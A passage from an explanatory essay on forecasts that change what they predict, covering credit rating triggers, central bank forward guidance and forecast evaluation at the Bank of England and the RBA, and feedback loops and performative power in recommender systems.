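Corporate credit ratings are also forecasts of default, and they can affect a borrower's costs more directly than a consumer's score does. Some loan contracts contain a rating trigger, a clause that raises the interest rate or imposes another penalty if an agency downgrades the firm. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers.

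*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm whose interest payments rise as its rating falls. The owners keep paying the firm's debts as long as that is worth more to them than defaulting. A lower rating makes the debt more expensive, so they default sooner, which makes the lower rating accurate. A "soft" set of ratings and a "tough" one can therefore be equally accurate. In one numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the firm's value under the tough ratings and close to zero under the soft ones.

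Manso concludes that an agency should choose the soft ratings, because they are no less accurate and fewer firms fail under them. Agencies have found this circularity awkward. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's then did the opposite and began testing whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm that fails this test can still deserve a good rating, if that rating keeps the trigger from going off.

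Manso suggests that each firm pay its agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives, which would give agencies a reason to prefer soft ratings. The fee has to be small compared with the agency's interest in its reputation, or the agency will inflate its ratings. Manso cites a study that found agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities. A published rule for choosing among accurate ratings would be easier to defend than a payment from the firm.

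Competition between agencies can remove the choice between tough and soft ratings. In the model, if a contract uses the lower of two agencies' ratings, only tough ratings survive, because either agency can make a tough rating come true by issuing it, which leaves its rival looking inaccurate. If the contract uses the higher rating, only soft ratings survive. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and eight an average.

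Soft ratings can also be fragile. A slight rise in interest rates can leave the tough ratings as the only accurate ones, so a highly rated firm may drop several grades at once or default. The case for soft ratings assumes that bankruptcy is the only source of waste, but tough ratings may be better if the threat of a downgrade stops managers from making bad investments.

The agency doesn't always have to choose between sets of accurate ratings. The model has only one such set if the interest rate is fixed, or under one standard assumption about how a firm's income varies. A lender and a firm may therefore remove the need to choose by leaving triggers out of their contract, although a firm that often has to renew short-term loans will still pay more after a downgrade.

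A downgrade can make a state's debt harder to repay by raising its interest rate. Suppose a state's debt equals a year's national income, and it refinances a fifth of that debt each year. If a downgrade adds two percentage points to the rate on new borrowing, the extra cost is 0.4% of national income in the first year and 2% by the fifth. In May 2010, after a downgrade of Greek debt, Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy publicly questioned the role of rating agencies in spreading crises. But Greece's finances were already in trouble, so the downgrade alone isn't enough to determine how much the agencies added to the crisis.

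*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* uses bank regulation to help separate the effect of a downgrade from the effect of the bad news that prompted it. International rules known as Basel II tie the capital that banks must hold to credit ratings. The requirement rises in steps, so some downgrades of a state are more likely than others to change it. The paper compares these downgrades with the others, an approach similar to the comparison around cut-offs in Wisconsin schools.

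## Central bank forecasts and guidance

Central banks publish forecasts partly to change what people do, whereas rating agencies affect borrowers mostly as a side effect of their work. Firms set prices and workers ask for pay rises based on the inflation they expect. If most of them expect 2%, their decisions help keep inflation near 2%, but if they expect 8%, they raise prices and ask for pay rises by more, which can be enough to keep inflation high. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, argues that a self-fulfilling wage-price spiral is much less likely if the public is confident that the central bank will meet its inflation target.

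The central bank also acts on its own forecasts. Its committee sets interest rates to bring inflation to a target, often 2%, and has to look ahead because a change in rates takes time to work. If staff forecast high inflation, the committee raises rates, people borrow and spend less, and inflation falls. A useful warning therefore helps prevent what it predicts. But if the committee does its job, a forecaster who always predicts that inflation will be at the target in three years' time will have a good record without knowing anything about the economy.

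### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and promises

A central bank can make three kinds of statement about next year, and each needs a different test.

| Statement | Example | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | We expect to raise rates to 5%, and inflation to be 2% | What happens to rates and inflation |
| Conditional forecast | If rates stay at 3%, inflation will be 4% | Inflation, but only if rates stay at 3% |
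| Promise | We will keep rates at 3% all year | What the bank does, whatever happens to inflation |

Many published central bank forecasts assume a path for interest rates that the bank's policymakers may not expect. The Bank of England uses the path implied by financial market prices. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) shows that this path has predicted the Bank's decisions poorly. In 2010 and 2011, for example, markets expected rate rises that did not happen. Some forecasts assume that rates will stay unchanged, which is least realistic in a crisis, when accurate forecasts matter most.

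Coroneo thinks that a forecast based on the interest-rate path the committee considers likely would be the most accurate. Several central banks, including Sweden's, publish such a path. The risk is that people will take it for a promise, and the committee may start to treat it as one too. Coroneo cites some evidence that previously announced paths influence later decisions. A central bank's forecast of its own interest rate could then be self-fulfilling, because the committee doesn't want to contradict it.

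### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Forward guidance is a central bank's statements about future interest rates. In January 2012 the committee that sets US interest rates announced that it expected to keep them exceptionally low until "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) point out in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* that this could be either a forecast or a commitment. They call a forecast of the economy and the committee's likely response Delphic guidance, after the Greek oracle, and a public commitment Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast.

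Rates were already close to zero, so the committee had little room to cut them. But it could promise to keep them there after the recovery had begun, when it would normally raise them. People who believed the promise would expect a boom, and would spend and invest more before it came. Once the recovery arrived, however, the committee would no longer need the promise and would prefer to raise rates to contain inflation. Only its reputation would hold it to its word, so the public might foresee the change and not believe the promise in the first place.

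The two readings can lead people to opposite decisions. A shopkeeper who takes "late 2014" as a forecast concludes that the economy will be weak for almost three more years, and puts off opening a second shop. If she takes it as a promise of cheap credit even after sales recover, she opens it now.

Professional forecasters seem to have read such statements largely as Delphic, at least before the 2008 crisis. Campbell and colleagues studied announcements from 1994 to 2007 that led markets to expect higher interest rates. Higher rates should raise unemployment and lower inflation, but after these announcements forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation. They apparently concluded that the committee had good news about the economy. A follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (2016), attributes these revisions entirely to Delphic guidance.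 In it, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues also estimate that Odyssean guidance helped the US economy from late 2011, but that in the first years after the crisis a simple rule for setting rates would have worked better than the guidance the committee gave.

The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until December 2015, so it never had to choose in late 2014 between keeping a promise and fighting inflation. The outcome therefore doesn't show which reading of "late 2014" was right. Naming conditions instead of a date is a clearer way to commit. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had proposed keeping rates at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. Outsiders could check such a promise against published figures, and the committee would be free to raise rates if inflation rose sharply.

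### Splitting a missed forecast

Suppose a central bank's staff forecast that inflation will be 4% next year if interest rates don't change. The committee then raises rates by two percentage points, and inflation turns out to be 2.3%. The forecast was for a year in which rates stayed the same, so the fact that inflation was 1.7 points lower doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Staff can go back to the model that produced the forecast, enter the actual interest rates and leave everything else alone. If this rerun gives 2.0%, the miss splits into two parts:

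2.3 − 4.0 = (2.0 − 4.0) + (2.3 − 2.0) = −2.0 + 0.3.

The first part, −2.0, is the model's estimate of the rate rise's effect, and the second, +0.3, is the remaining error. With the rate rise accounted for, the forecast was slightly too low, although it had looked much too high. Bernanke recommends reruns of this kind, which can also replace other assumptions, such as energy prices, with actual values.

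The rerun relies on the model's own estimate of what a rate rise does. If that estimate is wrong, the split will be wrong too, and checking the inflation figure won't expose the error.

| True effect of the rate rise | Inflation if rates had not changed | Error in the 4% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 points | 3.3% | 0.7 too high |
| −2.0 points, as in the model | 4.3% | 0.3 too low |
| −3.0 points | 5.3% | 1.3 too low |

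All three rows fit the observed 2.3%. In the first, the bank would credit its policy with a fall in inflation that was partly due to something else, such as cheaper oil.

The Lucas critique gives a general reason to doubt such estimates. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data depend on what people expected of policy at the time, so they may change when policy does. Suppose a central bank used to reverse its rate rises quickly, and firms learned to ignore them. A model fitted to data from those years will estimate that rate rises have little effect on prices. If firms now believe that the bank will keep going until inflation falls, they may hold their prices down much sooner, and the model will underestimate the effect. Perdomo describes the problem of forecasts that change what they predict as central to this critique.

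Economists responded by building models in which people form expectations about policy, but these models also rely on assumptions. COMPASS, the Bank of England's main model, was built on the assumption that people always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, so its forecasts tended to show inflation returning to 2%. Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop this assumption in a new framework.

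A central bank can't check its estimate with a holdout group because it has only one economy. The nearest substitute is to watch market prices in the half-hour around an announcement, when little else changes. But the revisions Campbell and colleagues found suggest that a surprise announcement changes people's view of the economy as well as of interest rates, so this comparison mixes two effects. At a minimum, the bank should record the effect it expects before it changes rates, and rerun the forecast with more than one model. If the models disagree about whether the remaining error is positive or negative, nobody should use that error to praise or blame the forecaster.

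### Steering by forecasts that anticipate the steering

A central bank might follow private forecasts of inflation instead of relying on its own model. In a 1997 paper, *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and the economist Michael Woodford showed why this can fail. Private forecasters account for the bank's expected response when they predict inflation. If they expect the response to work, their forecasts no longer show that a response is needed.

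In this simplified example, a rise in energy prices will push inflation from 2% to 6% unless the central bank acts. Private forecasters know this, but the bank sees only their forecast. Each one-point increase in interest rates lowers inflation by one point. The bank raises rates by a fixed amount for each point the forecast is above 2%, and the forecasters take this rule into account.

| Rate rise per point above 2% | Forecast and actual inflation | Rate rise | Extra rise if the published forecast is 0.1 points too high |
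|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 39 | 2.1% | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

The more strongly the bank reacts, the closer inflation gets to 2%, but the smaller the gap it reacts to between the forecast and 2%. With the strongest reaction, an unexpected error of a tenth of a point in the published forecast would double the rate rise and push inflation below zero. The bank can't hit 2% exactly, because the forecast would then be 2% whether or not energy prices had risen, and the bank wouldn't know when to act. As in the lockdown example, no forecast would then be consistent with the response to it.

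Bernanke and Woodford found that looser rules based on private forecasts have the opposite problem, because they can allow several self-consistent outcomes. They concluded that private forecasts can contain useful information but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy. A conditional forecast would also help in the example. If the bank asked what inflation would be at unchanged rates, the forecasters would answer 6%, and the bank could use that to work out how far to raise rates. But it would still need to know what effect a rate rise has, so the Lucas critique would still apply.

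Publishing a forecast based on the market's path for interest rates creates a related circularity. If the Bank of England forecasts 1.5% inflation on that path, below its 2% target, it is hinting that the path is too high. Traders then expect lower rates, and the forecast is based on a path they no longer expect. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem". *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) describes how readers had to work back from the inflation forecast to the interest rates the committee wanted. The forecast thus served as guidance, even though the committee did not expect it to come true.

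### Public forecasts and private knowledge

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued that a central bank's forecast can also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. In their model, each person wants to judge the economy correctly but also to match everyone else's judgment, as an investor who plans to sell soon might. Even an inaccurate public forecast helps with the matching, because everybody has seen it. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Society gains nothing from the matching itself, so the result can be worse than if nobody had published a forecast.

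The table applies the model to people who give three-quarters of the weight to matching others and one-quarter to being right. Their private information has a typical error of one percentage point.

| Typical error of the public forecast | Weight that would be most accurate | Weight people give it | Average squared error of their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | – | – | 1.00 |
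| 3 points | 10% | 31% | 1.33 |
| 1 point | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

The poor forecast makes people's judgments worse. The good one improves them, even though people still rely on it too heavily.

Lars Svensson, an economist who later helped set interest rates in Sweden, replied in 2006 that the model favours openness. In the model, making a public forecast more accurate can do harm only if the forecast's typical error is at least 2.8 times that of people's private information. Svensson thought it unlikely that a central bank's forecast would be that much worse than what individuals know. In the model, a public forecast at least as accurate as private information is also always better than none.

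The British evidence mostly supports Svensson. Coroneo found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters and significantly better than simple statistical benchmarks. The test is imperfect because professional forecasters read the Bank's forecasts, and because a firm may know far more about its own market than any economist does.

Morris and Shin also warned in 2005 that if traders rely on the central bank's forecast, market prices will reflect that forecast more and the traders' own knowledge less. A central bank that consults those prices may then mistake its own opinion for independent support. Svensson's reply doesn't settle this, since a forecast could improve everyone's judgment today while making it harder for the bank to discover its future mistakes.

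### Australia's 2024 guidance

In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until the country was moving towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. In November it cut the rate to 0.1% and added that it didn't expect to raise it for at least three years. From February 2021 it said that it did not expect the conditions for a rise to be met "until 2024 at the earliest". It raised the rate in May 2022, about 20 months before the start of 2024.

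That statement combined a promise about conditions with a forecast of when they would be met. The bank judged in May 2022 that its conditions had been met, so by its own account it kept the promise but got the forecast wrong. Many people, however, had taken the statement as a promise about the date. The governor had tried to correct this in February 2021, telling a journalist, "I haven't pledged anything". But the bank was also holding down the yield on government bonds that matured in April 2024, which made the date look like a commitment.

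The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* openly explains the confusion. The bank had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but feared that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. It seems to have wanted people to rely on its guidance as they would on a promise, while remaining free to revise it like a forecast. Borrowers bore part of the risk. For example, someone who took out a variable-rate mortgage in 2021 because they believed that rates would stay low until 2024 faced higher payments from 2022.

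The guidance may also have been partly self-defeating. Cheap credit supports spending, which raises inflation and brings the first rate rise closer. Nobody can tell how large this effect was, because the bank introduced several measures together and could not separate their effects on borrowing costs. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also raised energy prices. Similar mistakes were common elsewhere. In February 2022, Sweden's central bank still forecast that its first rise would come in 2024.

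Reuters' *Australia's central bank to limit forward guidance on interest rates* (2022) dates the review to mid-November of that year, six months after the rate rise. In the review, the bank acknowledged considerable damage to its reputation and concluded that it should have given a shorter or less specific timeframe and paid more attention to the chance of a strong recovery. It now prefers general, short-term guidance, sometimes gives none, and does not intend to publish a forecast of its own interest rate. It may still use stronger guidance when rates are near zero, but would prefer to tie that guidance to economic conditions.

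This is a good example of explaining a forecast, but the bank was judging itself. According to *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022), by the Australian policy research group CEDA, the reversal strengthened calls for an independent review of the bank. The government announced one in July 2022. The RBA Review (2023) was the first independent and comprehensive review since Australia adopted its current approach to monetary policy in the 1990s.

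### Bernanke's review and the changes in Britain

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He compared the Bank's forecasts with those of six other central banks and found that all had become much less accurate after the pandemic began, with the Bank in the middle of the group. The review was more critical of the Bank's tools, finding that some software was out of date, staff did tasks by hand that should have been automated, and they had too little time to learn from past errors.

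Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He advised staff to regularly identify large errors and their causes, especially errors that surprises in energy prices or interest rates don't explain. He also advised the committee to publish alternative scenarios and put less emphasis on the forecast based on the market's interest-rate path, but left open whether it should publish its own path instead. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review, which they thought exposed "deep-seated failings" despite its diplomatic language, and they identified a few more. One response in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024), calls the review a huge missed opportunity.

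The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, was the first result of the recommendation on errors. Staff reran the August 2021 forecast using the actual later values of energy prices, interest rates and other inputs. Energy prices accounted for about half of the peak error, and other global factors for most of the rest. The Bank had also raised interest rates further than the forecast assumed, which lowered inflation and made the error smaller than it would otherwise have been.

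The rerun doesn't rule out faults in the models. Taylor's account of the method shows that the 2021 models explained only part of the effect of global export prices. Staff estimated an additional effect afterwards by looking at which prices had risen. This estimate may well be right, but the models would not have predicted the additional effect even if staff had known the export prices in advance. The evaluation also found errors that outside shocks could not fully explain. After 2022 the Bank repeatedly underestimated inflation and wage growth, and it had overestimated unemployment since 2015. Staff found some evidence that higher interest rates had affected the economy faster than in the past, and changed their policy models accordingly. A rerun with an old model is unreliable when the economy's response to interest rates has changed in this way.

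The Bank published its evaluation methods and code, so outsiders can check the work. Its forecasts used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority of members only has to agree that they are reasonable baselines. The forecasts still assume the market's path for interest rates. Taylor argues that this path has recently been higher than the rates people expect, because investors demand extra compensation for risk. Inflation would fall below 2% on such a path, so the Bank had to assume stronger demand in its forecasts to bring inflation back to target. That demand didn't appear, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecast errors tended to be in the same direction.

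AI plays a small part in the Bank's own accounts of its forecasting. In 2024 Bernanke expected AI tools to become increasingly important and said central banks were preparing for them. According to the Bank's 2026 evaluation, it uses statistical models for the first two quarters of a forecast, then COMPASS together with more specialised models and human judgment. A machine-learning model might forecast the first two quarters well, since policy has little time to take effect. Using it to predict the effect of a new policy would be riskier, because it would have learned only from how people behaved under old ones.

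In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor could recall only one other case, in May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario. Scenarios show what the committee is worried about and how its decisions might depend on events. But none of the three was the best guess of the staff or the committee, and scenarios don't show how likely each outcome is. If inflation ends up near any one of them, the Bank can point to that one. Outsiders could still rerun each scenario with the energy prices and interest rates that followed, if the Bank keeps the models and assumptions behind it. The July report included a central projection again, alongside scenarios.

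## Recommender systems that predict clicks and choose what is shown

A central bank's forecast takes months to affect inflation, but a recommender system's forecast can affect clicks within seconds. The platform both makes the forecast and uses it. It puts the videos that a viewer seems most likely to click on at the top, which makes her even more likely to click on them, and her clicks then become training data for the next model.

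*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily viewers chooses what to show. For each request, software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It predicts how long the viewer will watch each one and whether she will like or share it, then combines these predictions into a score weighted by the platform's business goals. She receives the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. If the system underrates a video, she probably never sees it, and the platform gets no sign of the mistake, much as a lender that refuses a good borrower never learns that the loan would have been repaid.

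### Two equally good videos

Suppose a page has two slots and two equally appealing videos. Either video gets clicks from 6% of visitors in the first slot and 3% in the second. A new model predicts 4.6% for video A and 4.4% for video B, a difference due only to noise. The platform puts A first, so A gets 6% and B gets 3%, and a model retrained on these clicks predicts exactly those figures. From then on, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and A stays first. If the noise had favoured B, B would have stayed first instead, and the forecasts would have been just as accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from using the model never contradict it.

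The loop can also hold back a better video. Suppose B would be clicked on 8% of visits in the first slot and 4% in the second. While A is first, the recorded click rates are 6% for A and 4% for B, so A stays there. The page gets 10 clicks per 100 visits instead of the 11 it would get with B first. B would have to be more than twice as appealing as A to overtake it from the second slot.

If the platform knew that the second slot halves clicks, it could double B's figure and see the mistake. It can learn this by randomly swapping the videos on some visits. For these two equally good videos, about 750 visits in each order would give an 80% chance of detecting that A's click rate depends on its slot.

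### Performative power

How much such a loop matters depends on how strongly people respond to what the platform does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. Performative power is how far a platform can change participants' behaviour through its predictions. To calculate it, take one thing the platform could do differently, work out how much each participant's behaviour would change, and average over all participants. The power is the largest average that any available action would produce:

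*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))].

*z*(*u*) is what participant *u* does now, *z*(*u*, *f*) is what she would do if the platform took action *f*, "dist" measures the difference between them, and E is the expected value. The sum runs over all *n* participants.

In the example with equal videos, let *z* be a visitor's chance of clicking on A, and suppose the platform's only alternative is to swap the videos. The platform's performative power is then 3 percentage points. If *z* covered both videos and the measure added up the changes, it would be 6 points. A figure for performative power therefore means little without a statement of whose behaviour, which outcome and which actions it covers. The participants could be the people who make the videos instead of viewers, since they may change the length or description of their work when the platform changes how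 it predicts success.

Because the definition uses the largest effect of any action, measuring the effect of one action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added about five clicks per thousand showings, a 21% increase over the second slot's rate. Extending such a result to a whole population again requires assuming that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does. This is reasonable for search advertisements but doubtful for videos that people discuss with their friends.

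A platform with little power over its users can't do much better than learn what they already like. With more power, it can also gain by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or to make money from. Hardt and colleagues prove that the platform's power limits how much accuracy it can gain this way. A live comparison of two versions of its software doesn't show whether the version that performed better did so by learning more about users or by steering them more.

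Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is not the same as harm. A platform that can get millions of people to watch a different video could use that power to show them a better one.

### Moving search results up and down

Outsiders can measure some of this power without the platform's help, as Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt showed in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They wrote a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

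Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost 99% of them were on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Effect on clicks for the result Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Fell from 43% to 24% of clicks, a loss of 44% |
| Moved down two places | Fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half |
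| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes also present | A loss of 66% |

The last figure is the least certain, because it comes from the 3.2% of clicks on pages where Google would normally show a shopping box. It compares the normal page with one where the extension hid the boxes and advertisements.

However the results were arranged, the first one got the most clicks on average, as in the two-video example, so clicks didn't depend only on settled preferences. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they took its place. The top result's lead thus seems to come partly from its relevance and partly from its position.

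The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so they may not be typical, but the European Commission reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. The method also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users.

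The effect of position may vary between sites. It seemed even larger on Bing than on Google, but the Bing estimate is much less precise because it rests on only about 1% of the clicks.

To estimate how a change in clicks affects a business, an investigator also has to know how much of the business's traffic depends on the platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, with 70% of that arriving while the site is in one of the top two positions. If demotion reduces the site's clicks by 66%, and this figure is lowered by a fifth to allow for the weaker effect in second place, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

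### Rankings the platform did not use

A platform often wants to know how a new ranking would perform before adopting it. If it has randomly varied its old ranking and logged the probabilities, it may be able to work this out from past data. Suppose A and B are the unequal videos from before, and the platform has put B first on a random 10% of visits.

| Order shown | Visits | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Clicks per 100 visits |
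|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 90,000 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 10 |
| B first | 10,000 | 300 | 800 | 11 |

The second row shows that always putting B first would do better, but an analyst who compared only total clicks would keep A on top, because A has 5,700 and B has 4,400. If the chance of each order varied from visitor to visitor, the analyst would weight each visit by the inverse of the logged probability of the order shown, as the advertiser did to grade conditional forecasts.

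Without random variation, the second row would be empty. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that methods that rely on randomness in the log become severely biased if the old ranking had none. The number of possible rankings is also a problem, because ten videos can appear in about 3.6 million orders, most of which will never occur in the log. Analysts can simplify by assuming, for instance, that a video's clicks depend only on its own position. They then need data on just 100 combinations of video and position, but the estimate will be wrong if a video gets fewer clicks when it appears below a very similar one.

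Many items are also shown too rarely for a reliable estimate. In *COPF*, Li and Zou (2026) study systems that suggest whom to follow on a social network, and they guarantee every candidate some chance of appearing by occasionally choosing the suggestions at random. If the system does this on 5% of visits and picks 10 of 1,000 candidates, each candidate is guaranteed a chance of 0.05 × 10 / 1,000, or one in 2,000, per visit. The estimate for a neglected candidate may therefore rest on very few showings, each weighted very heavily. Li and Zou also have to assume that the log contains everything that affected both the choice of suggestions and the result, and that showing a suggestion to one person has only limited effects on others.

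A common shortcut for testing a new model is to hide some past clicks from it and check whether it can predict them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that this favours models similar to the one that chose what people saw. For example, researchers often test new methods on data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on what similar people liked, so methods that work the same way will probably do well.

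Even a good estimate from logged data mostly describes how viewers respond to a single page. It doesn't show what they will want after six months of the new ranking.

### Clicks and tastes

Suppose a viewer who has never watched horror clicks on a horror film in the top slot. The platform can't tell from that click alone whether she would have clicked on anything in that slot; would always have enjoyed horror, which the platform hadn't detected; or is acquiring a taste for it because the platform keeps recommending it.

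A researcher could tell them apart by randomly assigning viewers to different feeds and asking them, before and after, to rate films that the recommender had not chosen. *SimUSER* (2025) tried something similar with 50 viewers simulated by language models. The system recommended only action and horror, and the simulated viewers rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Their ratings of those genres tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages, while very different genres tended to get lower ratings. The design would suit a study of real people, but the result is weak evidence about them because the language models may have been imitating a well-known psychological effect, in which people come to like what they see often.

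Luo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which a Chinese video platform tried to reduce late-night viewing. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a ranking boost to short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of viewers, and ended for each viewer once one clip had appeared in their feed. The campaign instead raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

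Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence that they would watch such videos. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system then recommended more of them. On this reading, the campaign changed the system's forecast but not the viewers' tastes.

This is plausible for the first response, since one clip of less than 30 seconds is unlikely to give anyone a new taste. It is less certain for the following weeks, when the system was recommending more celebrity videos and viewers could have come to like them through repeated exposure. Usage figures alone can't rule that out.

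### Whether recommendations narrow what people watch

Recommendations could make people's viewing more alike even if nobody's tastes change. Chaney and colleagues showed this in simulated communities of 100 people with fixed preferences. They matched each person with the one the system rated most similar, and calculated the number of items both had chosen as a share of all the items either had chosen. They compared this overlap with what it would be if recommendations were based on everyone's true preferences.

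With a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining on choices the system had influenced, the overlap kept growing, but people didn't get more out of what they chose. The people the system served worst tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

A more recent simulation study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), helps explain why researchers have disagreed about this. At the end of a simulation, individual choices can appear more varied in communities that rely more on recommendations than in those that rely less. But within a single community, each person's choices become less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested.

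*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used chance variation in what Netflix subscribers saw to estimate the effect of recommendations. To check the estimates, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million subscribers. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows.

Another Netflix experiment gives more direct evidence about narrowing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million subscribers, comparing those whose recommender stayed frozen with others who received every improvement made over 60 days in early 2025. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to moderately popular ones, and barely changed viewing of the least popular half. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles,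 fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers who received the improvements also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

This is strong evidence that better recommendations don't have to concentrate viewing on a few hits. Aridor and colleagues explain that a system with little information about a viewer tends to fall back on popular titles, and a better system has to do so less often. But the researchers all worked at Netflix. Both groups in the experiment also had personalised recommendations, so it doesn't show how viewing would differ without any. It also doesn't directly test the simulations' claim about time, because a recommender can improve from one version to the next while years of feedback still gradually narrow what each person watches.

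### Predicting a preference the platform helps to form

For short-run clicks, a conditional forecast makes it much easier to say what counts as correct. In the example with two equally good videos, a correct forecast gives each a 6% click rate in the first slot and 3% in the second, which shows that neither deserves the top slot more than the other. But even an accurate click rate is useful to viewers only if clicks are a good guide to what they want.

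Economists often assume that choice reveals preference, and Aridor and colleagues argue accordingly that subscribers play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to the alternatives. They take the 0.37% rise in viewing hours in their experiment as a sign that the recommendations had improved. As evidence beyond the choice to play a title, they report that subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The share of plays that reached 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of positive ratings, perhaps because people were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped.

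Aridor and colleagues' own model suggests the objection that a play does not show whether a recommendation served the viewer well. In the model, a recommended title gets a bonus on top of what it is worth to the viewer, and she plays it if the total is greater than the value of doing something else. If a film is worth one unit less to her than reading a book, and the bonus is two units, she watches the film. That choice may still serve her well if the bonus represents the effort of searching that she has been spared, as they intend. But if the bonus is only the pull of whatever appears first, she would have been better off with the book, and the search experiment suggests that this pull can be strong.

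People can also want things that conflict. The Chinese platform ran its campaign because it accepted that late-night viewing can harm sleep and eventually drive people away. Many people who stay up watching videos might wish the next morning that they had slept, so the extra viewing does not necessarily show that they preferred videos to sleep. A system trained on viewing time would have no record of that regret.

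The hardest case is a lasting change in taste. A platform could correctly forecast how a viewer would respond to each of two feeds.

| Feed for the next six months | Horror films she would then enjoy | Documentaries she would then enjoy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly horror | 70% | 40% |
| Mostly documentaries | 40% | 70% |

Whichever feed the platform chooses, the user will develop tastes that suit it. The platform can't use her later clicks and ratings to justify its choice, because they would have supported the other feed just as well. Better forecasting doesn't help, since the forecast for each feed would already be right if the platform showed that feed.

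One possible test is whether she would endorse the same feed whichever taste she ended up with. If she would rather have had the documentaries even after becoming a horror fan, the platform has a reason to choose them that doesn't depend on a taste it created. If she would end up preferring whichever feed she got, the forecasts give the platform no basis for choosing for her, and it should ask her before the six months begin.

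## Who is responsible for the outcome

A platform that forecasts a viewer's response and also chooses her feed can't easily blame anyone else for the result. In lending, a scoring firm usually makes the forecast and a lender acts on it. If a bad score raises a borrower's interest rate and she then defaults, people at the firm can say they only made the prediction, and people at the lender can say they only relied on it.

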